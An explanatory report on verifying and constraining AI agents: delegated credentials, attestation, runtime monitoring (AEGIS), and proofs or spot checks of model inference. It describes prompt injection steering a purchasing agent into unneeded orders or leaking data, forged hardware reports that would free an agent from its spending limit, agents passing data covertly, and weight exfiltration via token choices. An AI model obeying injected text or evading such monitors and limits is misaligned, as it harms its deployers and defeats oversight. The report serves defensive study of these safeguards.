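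Their prototype used seven evaluators of five kinds. A low-risk action needed three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk action needed four from at least three kinds. He and Yu ran 10,000 synthetic requests through it, of which 2,400 were unsafe, for example because they relied on outdated information or targeted a protected system. The prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400. A simpler check of the written policies let 336 of them through because the information it used was stale or incomplete. The average decision took 58.3 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 171.3 milliseconds. That delay is small for an action such as deleting a server, but He and Yu advise against imposing it on routine work.

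The narrow credential mattered as well as the vote. It covered one resource and typically lasted 300 seconds for destructive actions and 120 seconds for emergencies. The standing credentials used for comparison covered 450 resources on average. In 300 tests, He and Yu tried to use an approved credential for another action, on another resource or after it had expired, and the prototype refused every attempt. With the vote but without the narrow credentials, all 300 attempts would have succeeded.

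He and Yu got these results in a simulated cloud, using kinds of danger they had chosen in advance. The design also requires trust in the evaluators, the service that issues credentials and the store that keeps the records. Seven evaluators that all read the same outdated map of the system can make the same mistake, so the number of votes may overstate the protection.

### Showing that a request meets a policy without revealing everything

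He and Yu's evaluators need to read the details of a request, which may be confidential. Suppose B's limit with Northway comes from a private contract. B could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the host that its order is within the limit without disclosing the limit. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes how this could work.

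The agent gives the host a public statement x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t). Here id is the agent's public identifier, h_q is a hash of the request, h_c is a hash of the circumstances, pid identifies the policy, n is a nonce and t is the time. The agent keeps the underlying information secret and proves that it satisfies four conditions:

- The agent knows the private key and random number that produce id.
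- The secret request has the hash h_q.
- The secret description of the circumstances has the hash h_c.
- The policy permits the request, given those circumstances and the agent's private attributes, such as its contract limit.

The host accepts the request if the proof is valid, n is new and t falls within the allowed period. B cannot reuse a proof for a €35 order to authorise a €60 order, because the two requests have different hashes.

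Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype with Groth16, a widely used proof system. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, creating a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking one took 309 milliseconds. Each proof was 805 bytes. These times include starting the software for every run. Zhou found that checking a different Groth16 proof took about 1.3 milliseconds, so a host that kept the software running could probably check proofs much faster.

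The prototype covers only part of the design. It leaves out the circumstances, has one fixed policy and handles a single agent, so nobody has yet tested the design on a chain like the company's. Groth16 also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from it could forge proofs. The analysis excludes stolen secrets and attacks that compromise the gateway, the program that checks the proofs. A valid proof does not correct a badly written policy.

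The most important limitation, which Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise, is that a valid proof does not guarantee that the system carries out the request the agent proved acceptable. For example, a gateway might approve a payment of €35, and faulty or malicious software might then send €350. If the host that checks the proof also makes the payment, it can compute the hash of the actual payment order and compare it with h_q, but it has to see the order to do so. If separate systems do the checking and the paying, the gateway needs evidence of what the other system runs or did. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest TEEs, remote attestation or verifiable receipts, but leave the problem open.

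Circumstances can also change between the check and the action. A last-minute recheck like He and Yu's shortens that interval but doesn't eliminate it.

### The authorised agent that hostile text misleads

Suppose B visits Northway's website to check the price of paper, and someone has planted a sentence there telling purchasing agents to reorder immediately. The model treats the sentence as an instruction, and B signs an order for €40 of paper that the company doesn't need. The host pays because the signature is genuine, the permissions are valid and the amount is within the limit. This attack, called prompt injection, is an example of what security researchers have long called the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program to misuse authority it legitimately holds.

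None of the three designs reliably prevents prompt injection. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state that their proof establishes nothing about the agent's reasoning. He and Yu do not claim to stop these attacks, though their evaluators might reject the resulting request if it were visibly dangerous. Zhou's system records hashes of what each agent received and produced, so investigators can trace where the hostile text entered, but only after the attack. Zhou also cites records of a research assistant built by the chip maker NVIDIA, in which these attacks succeeded in every trial without defenses.

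Signed permissions therefore protect the company mainly by being narrow. The planted sentence can still cause wasted spending at Northway, up to €40 per order until 10 October, but it cannot make the host pay a stranger. For larger decisions, Larsson adds a requirement that two people or agents from different branches of the organisation approve the request. If they don't answer in time, it goes to someone else and is never approved by default. An attacker could still try to stay below the threshold by making several smaller requests.

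### The state of the standards

Delegation chains are useful across many hosts only if the hosts agree on a format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Sharif's framework and Larsson's protocol are both individual submissions. Sharif's draft is informational and runs until February 2027. Larsson intended the protocol to become a formal standard, but no working group had adopted the draft, which was set to expire on 5 October 2026.

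The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, whose authors include employees of Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, is further along in the standards process. An IETF working group on identities for software has adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, according to the IETF's record of the proposal from September 2026. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, but the IETF has not yet approved it as a standard. The proposal applies existing standards, including OAuth, to agents instead of inventing a new protocol, which should make it easier for ordinary cloud and API hosts to use.

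In the United States, NIST is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre is considering a demonstration project, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), which sets no requirements. The centre invited comments until 2 April on questions that included how to identify, authorise and audit agents and how to limit prompt injection. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses and is due to present NIST's next steps on 10 November 2026.

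## Proving which software is running

A signature shows which key approved a payment, but not which program was using the key, so a host that checks only signatures would not detect an altered program. With remote attestation, the hardware reports which software it loaded. A host can then refuse keys, network access or payments to any machine whose report doesn't match approved software.

### From source code to key release

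*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's vocabulary for proving which software a machine is running. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares this evidence with *reference values*, which describe approved software, and with *endorsements*, such as a chip maker's statement that a processor is genuine. The *relying party* acts on the verifier's result. A bank, for example, might refuse to deal with a computer in an unknown state.

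Suppose the company from the earlier example moves agent B to a rented machine and gives it a small wallet. The payment service no longer checks B's orders, so the spending limit has to be in the software on that machine. One line of the program sets the limit at €40, and the program compares each payment with it before signing. The company's key service is the relying party, and it should release the wallet key only to this program. The process has six steps:

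1. The company publishes the program's source code and instructions for building it. The finished program has a hash that begins, say, 3fa1. The company gives this hash to the verifier as a reference value.
2. The rented machine starts a TEE. The processor hashes the first piece of software before running it, that software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the agent's program.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys and asks for the wallet key. The key service replies with a nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
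4. The processor signs a report containing the hashes, the nonce, a hash of the temporary public key and the version of its own built-in software, or firmware.
5. The verifier checks the signature, nonce and firmware version, and compares the hashes with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the wallet key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it.

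Suppose the machine's owner changes the 40 in that line to 4,000 and rebuilds the program. Its hash now begins with c07e. The altered program cannot substitute the old hash, because the software beneath it measured the program before it started. The verifier has no reference value for c07e, so the key service does not release the wallet key. The owner can still run the altered program, but it cannot spend money from the wallet.

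An agent updated with a harmless bug fix would also be denied the key, because the hash doesn't show what changed. The company has to approve a new hash for every update, so whoever controls the list of approved hashes decides which future versions of the agent can get the key.

Phala's software kit, dstack, works in much this way. It ties an application's identity to its operating system, the hardware report, the key service's policy and a file that lists the application's programs and settings, so changing a setting can block the key just as changing the code can. Outsiders may have less to check, because Phala's public interface provides reports only for applications that have opted in.

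The signature in step 4 depends on a chain of keys. According to Intel, one key on its processors signs the report, and a second, the Provisioning Certification Key, is used to certify the first. Intel certifies the second key. Anyone who obtained the second key from a genuine machine could certify their own report-signing keys and use them to sign reports describing software that never ran.

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a report from the main processor covers only part of the system. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a protected mode and produce their own reports, which dstack accepts. Birkholz and colleagues describe how one component can collect evidence from the others and send it all to the verifier. The verifier must also confirm that the main processor and the GPU are in the same machine. Otherwise, someone could combine a report from their own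 main processor with one from a GPU elsewhere.

### Connecting the hash to readable code

A hash is useful to outsiders only if they can find out what the software with that hash does. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then read the code, build it and compare the hashes. But many build tools insert dates or introduce other small differences into the file, which change the hash.

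The agent's developers can make their own program reproducible, but the cloud provider supplies some of the software beneath it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, finds gaps at all three of the largest providers:

- Google publishes the firmware file for its protected virtual machines and signs its hash. It has not published the source code for that file, and outsiders cannot reproduce the build. The host also supplies some start-up code for which Google publishes no signed reference values.
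- Microsoft has published the source code of the layer that runs beneath a customer's system on Azure. But customers have no way to confirm that the running copy came from that source.
- Amazon's Nitro system does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's TEEs do. Amazon signs the report itself, which makes checking simple but means that customers have to trust Amazon.

A customer who has checked every line of the agent's program still relies on the cloud provider. That may be acceptable when the purpose is to constrain an agent, since a large provider has little reason to help a stranger's agent evade a spending limit. It is a bigger problem for people who want to keep secrets from the provider.

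### What a matching hash leaves open

The key service in the example would notice some problems and miss others.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The owner edits the agent's program | The hash differs, so the service withholds the key |
| The owner resends yesterday's report | The nonce is wrong, so the service withholds the key |
| The firmware lacks a security patch | The report gives the old version, so the verifier can reject it |
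| The approved program fails to apply the limit to refunds | The hash matches, so the service releases the key |
| The program downloads a harmful tool an hour later | The service has already released the key |
| The model obeys a sentence planted on a website | The program is still the approved one, so a new report would also pass |

A genuine report shows that a particular make of hardware loaded particular software, but that software may still be unsafe, as the refund bug illustrates.

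Developers can extend the guarantee to some downloads. The measured program can contain the hashes of the model's weights and of each permitted tool, and load only files that match. The report then covers those files indirectly. But this doesn't work for an agent that writes and runs new code, as Qu and colleagues' level 4 agents would, because nobody can list that code's hashes in advance.

Even a complete list would not make the model's behavior predictable, because the weights have the same hash whether the model refuses a fraudulent order or places it. Similarly, Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

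A host can ask for a new report every hour and cut off network access if the machine fails the check. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware timer that restarts a machine unless it keeps receiving fresh, favourable results. But the company cannot take back a wallet key that a program has already copied elsewhere. It would have to move the money to a new wallet before the copied key is used.

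### Attesting to behavior on a supercomputer

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking what an agent does after it starts. The proposed system, AEGIS, is for scientific supercomputers, where many researchers share machines and storage. An agent there usually has all the permissions of the researcher it works for. Prompt injection through a shared data file can make the agent leak confidential data in its ordinary encrypted requests to the company that provides its model.

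AEGIS starts with a profile of what the agent's task requires, including which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. The system signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number so that an attacker cannot swap in a more permissive one. A probe in each machine's kernel records when the agent opens files, transfers data, connects to the network or starts a program. Every second, each machine sends a signed bundle of these records to a central verifier.

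Depending on how serious the breach is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared storage, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, the verifier raises an alert because the two agents may be passing data.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack three times each on a 256-core machine, and AEGIS detected all twelve. The median delay was about half a second, since each attack began halfway through a one-second interval. With an interval of a tenth of a second, the delay fell to 50 milliseconds, while the verifier's processor use rose from 0.039% to 0.439%. The probe had a larger overhead, adding 24.0% to the running time of tests that only opened files and 28.3% to that of tests that only read them. Most of the mixed workloads in a separate controlled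 study slowed by less than 5%.

AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, which is too few to estimate how often it would raise them in normal use. It also depends on the profile being complete, because if the profile mistakenly omits a restriction on something, using it does not count as a violation.

An agent can do some damage in half a second. The median amount of data sent before AEGIS detected the attack ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is more than the 32 bytes of a typical private key. AEGIS is not quite a protocol-level constraint, because the host responds only after carrying out the forbidden action. Li and colleagues suggest that sensitive resources may need a check before the action.

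They also assume that the kernel, the software that collects the records and the job scheduler are trustworthy. This is reasonable on a university's own cluster, but on a stranger's machine, the owner could alter all three and send false records. Hardware attestation could reveal such changes, but only if the owner cannot forge the hardware's reports.

### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that anyone with physical access to a server could forge its reports cheaply. The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cost less than $1,000, while an earlier study had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. The table compares the *TEE.fail* attack with WireTap, which other work had disclosed a month earlier. The times in the table come from the Ritual employee's essay. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's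 SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Systems broken | SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time needed | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel machines that had every security update. With it, they could sign any report, even on a computer with no TEE. In the example of agent B, an attacker could run the program with the €4,000 limit, sign a report containing the approved hash 3fa1, and receive the wallet key.

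The researchers tested forged reports against working software. BuilderNet assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could read its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also broke the guarantees of applications built with dstack. Another forged report passed a test version of the smart contracts that Automata, a company that verifies attestations on blockchains, provides to many other projects.

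In the most important result for AI models, Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA GPU report from another computer as their own. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets attackers run AI workloads "without any TEE protections". A customer could believe a GPU was keeping a model and its data secret while the machine's owner was reading both.

Better protection for the report-signing keys would not be enough, because attackers can extract other keys too. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data confidential, relies on one master key that all its validating computers share. Chuang and colleagues obtained that master key without forging a report, by extracting a different key from a single computer. On AMD processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

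Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to prevent attacks that require physical access. Intel did not issue an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and said that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD planned no firmware update. Their position is consistent, because they designed these TEEs for guarded data centres. But many blockchain projects had adopted TEEs so that users would not have to trust the machine's operator, and some had argued that physical attacks were too expensive to worry about.

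Chip makers can often repair flaws in the software around a TEE. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how Intel releases corrected components and updates the signed reference so verifiers can identify unpatched machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 review in which Google and Intel looked for weaknesses together. Such patches don't help against TEE.fail, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like it to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

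### When nobody knows who owns the machine

*Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, the company that developed BuilderNet, points out that an attestation report identifies the processor model, firmware and loaded software, but not the machine's location. A server in a garage therefore produces the same kind of report as one in a guarded data centre.

A company that rents a server from Google usually doesn't need that information from the report. It has a contract with Google and can sue if something goes wrong. Guards and biometric locks also protect the server, so an insider could still carry out the attack but would have to get equipment in and out unnoticed. On a permissionless compute market, the machine's owner may be anonymous and keep it at home. If the machine holds an agent's wallet key, the owner also has a financial reason to attack it.

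For the processors it covers, TEE.fail shows that users of an agent running in a TEE on a volunteer's machine have to trust the volunteer. The volunteer could take the agent's money or replace the agent with an altered version that still appeared genuine. Hu and Rong had written in *Sovereign Agents* that an agent could run this way without its users having to trust the volunteer.

A deployer who owns the machine is more troubling for constraints on agents, because they could forge a report that an agent has a spending limit when it has none. A host that relied on the report would then admit an agent that the rule was meant to exclude.

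Having many operators run the same program makes errors easier to catch, because one honest operator can reveal that another's result is wrong. It doesn't help protect a secret that they all hold, since any of them can leak it. With 50 independent operators and a 1% chance that each is dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 40%.

This weakness could also help the authorities. If Spore.fun's agents run on vulnerable processors, an investigator who had one of the machines could probably extract the wallet key and move the money, despite Hu and Rong's claim that nobody can seize it. If a lineage of copies shared a wallet, one machine might be enough to seize the money they all use. The investigator would still have to find that machine, and other copies might keep running until their rent was due.

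### Proving who has custody of the machine

Most proposed repairs add a statement about who owns or controls the machine. The simplest is a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. A key service refuses every other processor, even if its report is otherwise valid.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement from a data centre's owner that a particular machine belongs to its fleet. The statement includes the machine's identifier, which also appears in the machine's attestation reports. A verifier accepts the machine only if the two identifiers match and it trusts the signer. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an IETF draft that expires in January 2027, specifies the format.

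POE would stop someone from buying a server, attacking it at home and presenting it as part of a known data centre. But it depends on accurate records. Flashbots warns that a stolen machine keeps its identifier until someone resets it, and that a dishonest data centre could hand over an endorsed machine. The draft has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement. Intel's tool makes each endorsement valid for five years by default, so a machine stolen after one year could still pass as part of the data centre for up to four more years, unless the verifier learned of the theft some other way. Bronk and colleagues advise owners to set shorter periods.

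The system is also unfinished. The first version of the tool, announced on Intel's forum by a moderator, Benny_Intel, extracts the identifiers but does not yet produce the signed endorsements.

Flashbots has developed a more demanding protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It links the processor's report to a second report from a physical or virtual security chip that the data centre's owner vouches for. When a customer rents a whole machine, DCEA also measures the software that runs outside the TEE and manages it, which POE does not cover. Flashbots has built a prototype on Google Cloud, but many providers don't give customers the necessary access to the security chip.

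An alliance called Proof of Cloud takes a third approach, in which people confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. The provider does not have to sign anything, but someone has to check every processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the alliance's public register cannot yet answer queries, so smart contracts cannot use it.

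Azure and Amazon's Nitro already sign statements that identify them as the host. Google doesn't do this for its ordinary protected virtual machines, but it signs reports for a more restricted service that runs customers' programs in containers. Since the attacks, Secret Network has let machines on Azure join automatically, while machines elsewhere need individual approval or a vote. According to the essay, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

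The repairs therefore make attestation more reliable by bringing back an identifiable party. A named data centre can confirm that it has the machine, but it can also switch the machine off or obey a court order, so the incapacitation gap is smaller for an agent running there. On hosts with no identifiable party, a valid report is much weaker evidence that a constraint is in place. Researchers are working on processors that would protect their keys even from someone with physical access to the chip. As part of that work, a four-year programme is developing a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon.

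## Proving that a computation was done correctly

Remote attestation identifies the model a machine ran and adds little overhead, but it works only if the chip's keys have stayed secret. To avoid relying on the chip, a host has to check the computation itself.

Suppose the payment service adds a rule that it pays large orders only if a particular open-weight model has read the order and answered "routine". The service has no GPUs, so it hires a contractor to run the model. The contractor could save money by running a smaller model, which is the danger that motivates *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). He could also take a bribe and answer "routine" without running anything. The service couldn't detect either from the answer alone. It lacks *computational integrity*, which is Allen and colleagues' term for the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated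 input.

The service can demand a mathematical proof with each answer, accept answers unless someone challenges them, or recheck a random sample.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

One way to check a computation is to run the model again and compare the answers, but on GPUs the answers can differ even if nobody tampered with either run. GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

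According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), traced the variation between runs to the number of requests a server processes together, which changes with its load. Their remedy was GPU code whose results don't depend on that number, though results can still differ between types of GPU.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the contractor cheated.

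### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Running a trained model is called inference. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves inference for open-weight models. It avoids rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and has exactly one correct result at every step. In the example, the process would go as follows:

1. The model's publisher computes a commitment to the whole-number weights, a short value that works like a hash. Anyone with the published weights can recompute it. The service must not take the commitment from the contractor, who could supply one for a different model.
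2. The service sends the order and a random number, which settles any random choices the model makes. This stops the contractor from rerunning the model until it gives the answer he wants. He could still refuse to answer whenever he disliked the number, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.
3. The contractor runs the model and commits to the intermediate values. For a model with 32.5 billion weights and a text of 4,096 tokens, the commitments cover about 117 billion numbers, including the weights.
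4. The contractor proves that these numbers satisfy a set of constraints, which hold only if every step of the computation is correct.
5. The service checks the proof, for which it needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

A constraint can be a simple inequality. Suppose one step divides 37 by 8 and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, c. The constraint is 0 ≤ 37 + 4 − 8c < 8. The middle expression equals 1 if c is 5, which satisfies the constraint, but 9 if c is 4 and −7 if c is 6, which both violate it. For functions that are harder to write as arithmetic, the constraint requires the input and output to appear together in a published table.

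The proof system calculates modulo a prime number, p = 2,130,706,433, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Without further limits, someone could cheat by using a false value that satisfies a constraint only because the numbers wrap. Solberg proves bounds that keep the quantities in each constraint too small to wrap.

Checking billions of constraints one by one would defeat the purpose. The *sumcheck* method lets the service verify a huge sum using a few random points. Suppose the contractor claims that g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

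1. The contractor adds up the cases for y only and sends the result, 5x + 2. The service puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 + 7 = 9, as claimed.
2. The service picks a random x, say 4. The formula 5x + 2 now gives 22.
3. The contractor sends g(4, y) = 4 + 14y. The service puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 4 + 18 = 22.
4. The service picks a random y, say 3. The formula gives 46, and g(4, 3) is indeed 4 + 6 + 36 = 46.

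If the contractor had claimed a total of 10, he would have had to send a false formula in place of 5x + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x, which Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ possible values. Each variable takes one round, so a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. At the end, the contractor must reveal the value of the committed data at the chosen point, and he can't change that data after learning the service's choices. In practice, a hash of the messages so far supplies the random values, so the contractor can send the whole proof as one file.

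The table gives recent performance figures for Sable and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The Sable figures come from Solberg's own tests. FlashProve's times come from *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival method.

| | Sable, shorter text | Sable, longer text | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights |
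| What the proof covers | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | One new token after a prompt of 1,024 |
| Hardware | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One H100 GPU |
| Proving time | 92.5 seconds | 397.5 seconds | 58.8 seconds |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 345.7 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Checking time | 18.8 seconds | 40.2 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | No | Yes |

Proving times have fallen quickly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an earlier proof system would need about 23 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens and 18 days to check it. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to produce a proof for 2,048 tokens with a model of 13 billion weights.

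A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 US cents and takes 50 times as long as the inference. This overhead may be acceptable for one decision about a large order. But if an agent called the model 50 times, with 4,096 tokens each time, proving every call would take about 77 minutes on one GPU and cost $3.20.

Checking the proof also takes about ten times as long as running the model, which took 1.86 seconds on the GPU. A host with its own GPU and the public weights could rerun the whole-number model instead. The proof is more useful when the host has neither, or when the contractor must convince many parties or a later auditor. The proof is too large for a smart contract, though. Solberg plans a second, smaller proof that the first passes its check, but has built only part of it.

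Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the model's weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could reconstruct them all. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but it rules out Sable for one whose weights must stay secret. Allen and colleagues note that people in cryptocurrency often call any compact proof "zero-knowledge".

FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg points out that its standard proof covers only one token, that it does not check random choices, and that it accepts a reply cut short as a valid shorter reply. When weights are secret, a provider could also commit to a sham model that takes almost no computation to run, then produce a valid proof that it ran that model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a paper by Gong, Liu and Li on this "Hollow-LLM attack". A host therefore needs other evidence that the committed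 weights belong to a model worth trusting.

The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. On a standard set of texts, its preferred next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 81.8%, against 83.2% for the original. If the service had tested its screening rule on the original, it would have to retest the rule on the whole-number version.

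Some newer work tries to avoid this overhead. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove that replies from ordinary GPU servers were computed correctly, without changing how the servers run the model. Song is an independent researcher reporting his own results, and his main measurement, 450.2 seconds, is for a model of only 0.6 billion weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model piece by piece, with proofs of under 4 kB, but the largest complete layers it measured had a width of 128, compared with 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B.

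*Maverick* describes a method in which the server runs the model without producing a proof, and the client checks the server's multiplications as they arrive, using data prepared in advance. For Llama 4, the client stores 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB of weights. Because there is no proof, the payment service would have to act as the client to use this method.

### Optimistic verification

In an optimistic scheme, nobody proves anything unless there is a dispute. The contractor posts an answer and a deposit. The answer becomes final after a set period, unless a challenger who has rerun the model posts a different one. A smart contract then has to settle the dispute, although it can't run the model.

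*Game of Coding* (2026) explains how it does so, using a method from Arbitrum, a system for processing blockchain transactions more cheaply. The contract treats the computation as a chain of steps and looks for the first step on which the parties disagree. Suppose the model has 64 layers, and both parties have committed to their results after each layer. They started from the same order but ended with different answers.

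| Layer after which they compare results | Outcome | Where the first disagreement must be |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Same | Layers 33 to 64 |
| 48 | Different | Layers 33 to 48 |
| 40 | Same | Layers 41 to 48 |
| 44 | Different | Layers 41 to 44 |
| 42 | Different | Layers 41 to 42 |
| 41 | Same | Layer 42 |

The contract now needs to compute only layer 42, starting from the result both parties agree on. Whoever gave the wrong result for that layer loses the deposit.

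A whole layer of a large model is still too much computation for a smart contract to check, so the parties have to keep narrowing the dispute within the layer. Systems like Arbitrum narrow a dispute to a single processor instruction. According to *TAO* (2025), existing virtual machines cannot step through GPU code this way, and rounding differences would make honest parties disagree. Its protocol narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and ignores differences within a tolerance measured for that operation. A coordinator then checks the disputed result against a mathematical limit on rounding error. If the limit is too loose to settle the dispute, a committee votes, and the outcome depends on the committee's honesty.

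*Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of the floating-point operations, so that honest parties get identical results. This leaves less room for disagreement than a tolerance does, but everyone has to use software that enforces the order. *Verde* also covers disputes about training.

If nobody disputes the answer, the only extra computation is the challengers' reruns. With one challenger, the model runs twice in total, whereas a Sable proof takes as long as about 50 runs. However, the service has to hold the payment until the challenge period ends, because it may be unable to get the money back once it has paid.

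The scheme also needs at least one honest challenger who has the weights and the order and is actively checking answers. *VeriLLM* (2025) explains why there may be none, a problem called the Verifier's Dilemma. While the contractor is honest, challengers spend money on reruns and never win a reward, so they stop checking, and the contractor can then cheat. If a rerun costs €0.01 and one answer in 10,000 is false, a challenger needs a reward of €100 per false answer caught to break even.

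### Spot checks

The service could also pay for the order at once and have someone recheck a random sample of answers later. This won't stop a false answer from taking effect, but it can reveal a contractor who cheats regularly.

The checker has to allow for small differences that arise even when the contractor runs the model correctly. In *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the contractor and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match, and where they differ, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. A contractor who uses a cheaper version of the model produces more mismatches. The test requires no extra work from the contractor, and with 300 tokens it could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each.

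A one-word answer, such as "routine", gives the checker very little to compare, so the service would have to combine several hundred answers or require the model to write out its reasons.

Ong and colleagues have the contractor also send a fingerprint of the model's internal values. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 16 kB for a reply of 2,000 tokens. The checker runs the model on the finished text and compares the internal values with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In their tests, the method detected every change to the prompt or to the precision of the calculation, and raised no false alarms on different types of GPU.

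A dishonest contractor can exploit whatever variation the checker allows. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who smuggles a model's secret weights out through its replies. If the checker would accept either of two tokens, the attacker can send one bit of information by choosing between them. A stricter test slows the leak but raises more false alarms.

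A client can also sample within a single computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the server commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, the client receives about 3.4 MB, and the check takes 12.44 milliseconds. For comparison, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, though its proof was only 183 kB. The protocol is faster because the client checks only a small part of the computation, so it can miss a change that affects only the rest.

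### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction f of the contractor's answers is false and the service checks k answers at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a correct answer, so all k of them do with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one false answer is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of answers are false and the service checks 60, its chance of finding at least one false answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sixty checks are enough whether the contractor has given a thousand answers or a million. If only 1% are false, 60 checks give a 45% chance, and the service needs 299 to reach 95%.

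The formula assumes that the contractor can't predict which answers the service will check, and that a check always detects a false answer. If a check detects only 80% of false answers, the effective value of f falls from 5% to 4%, and 60 checks will detect at least one false answer about 91% of the time.

Spot checks work well against a contractor who has switched to a cheaper model, since most of his answers come from it. They are weak against one who answers honestly until a very profitable order arrives and falsifies only that answer. If one answer in 10,000 is false, 60 checks have about a 0.6% chance of finding it.

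### How large a deposit must be

A deposit can make even a small risk of being caught unattractive. Suppose the contractor gains g by cheating if he gets away with it, and loses a deposit D if the service catches him, which happens with probability p. On average he earns (1 − p)g − pD. Cheating is unprofitable if this is negative, which means that

D > g(1 − p)/p.

If the service checks one answer in a hundred, p is 1% and the deposit must exceed 99 times the gain, or €3,960 for a €40 bribe. If it checks one answer in ten, the deposit must exceed only €360, but the service pays for ten times as many reruns. If the contractor could keep the bribe even after being caught, the deposit would have to exceed g/p, which is €4,000 when p is 1%.

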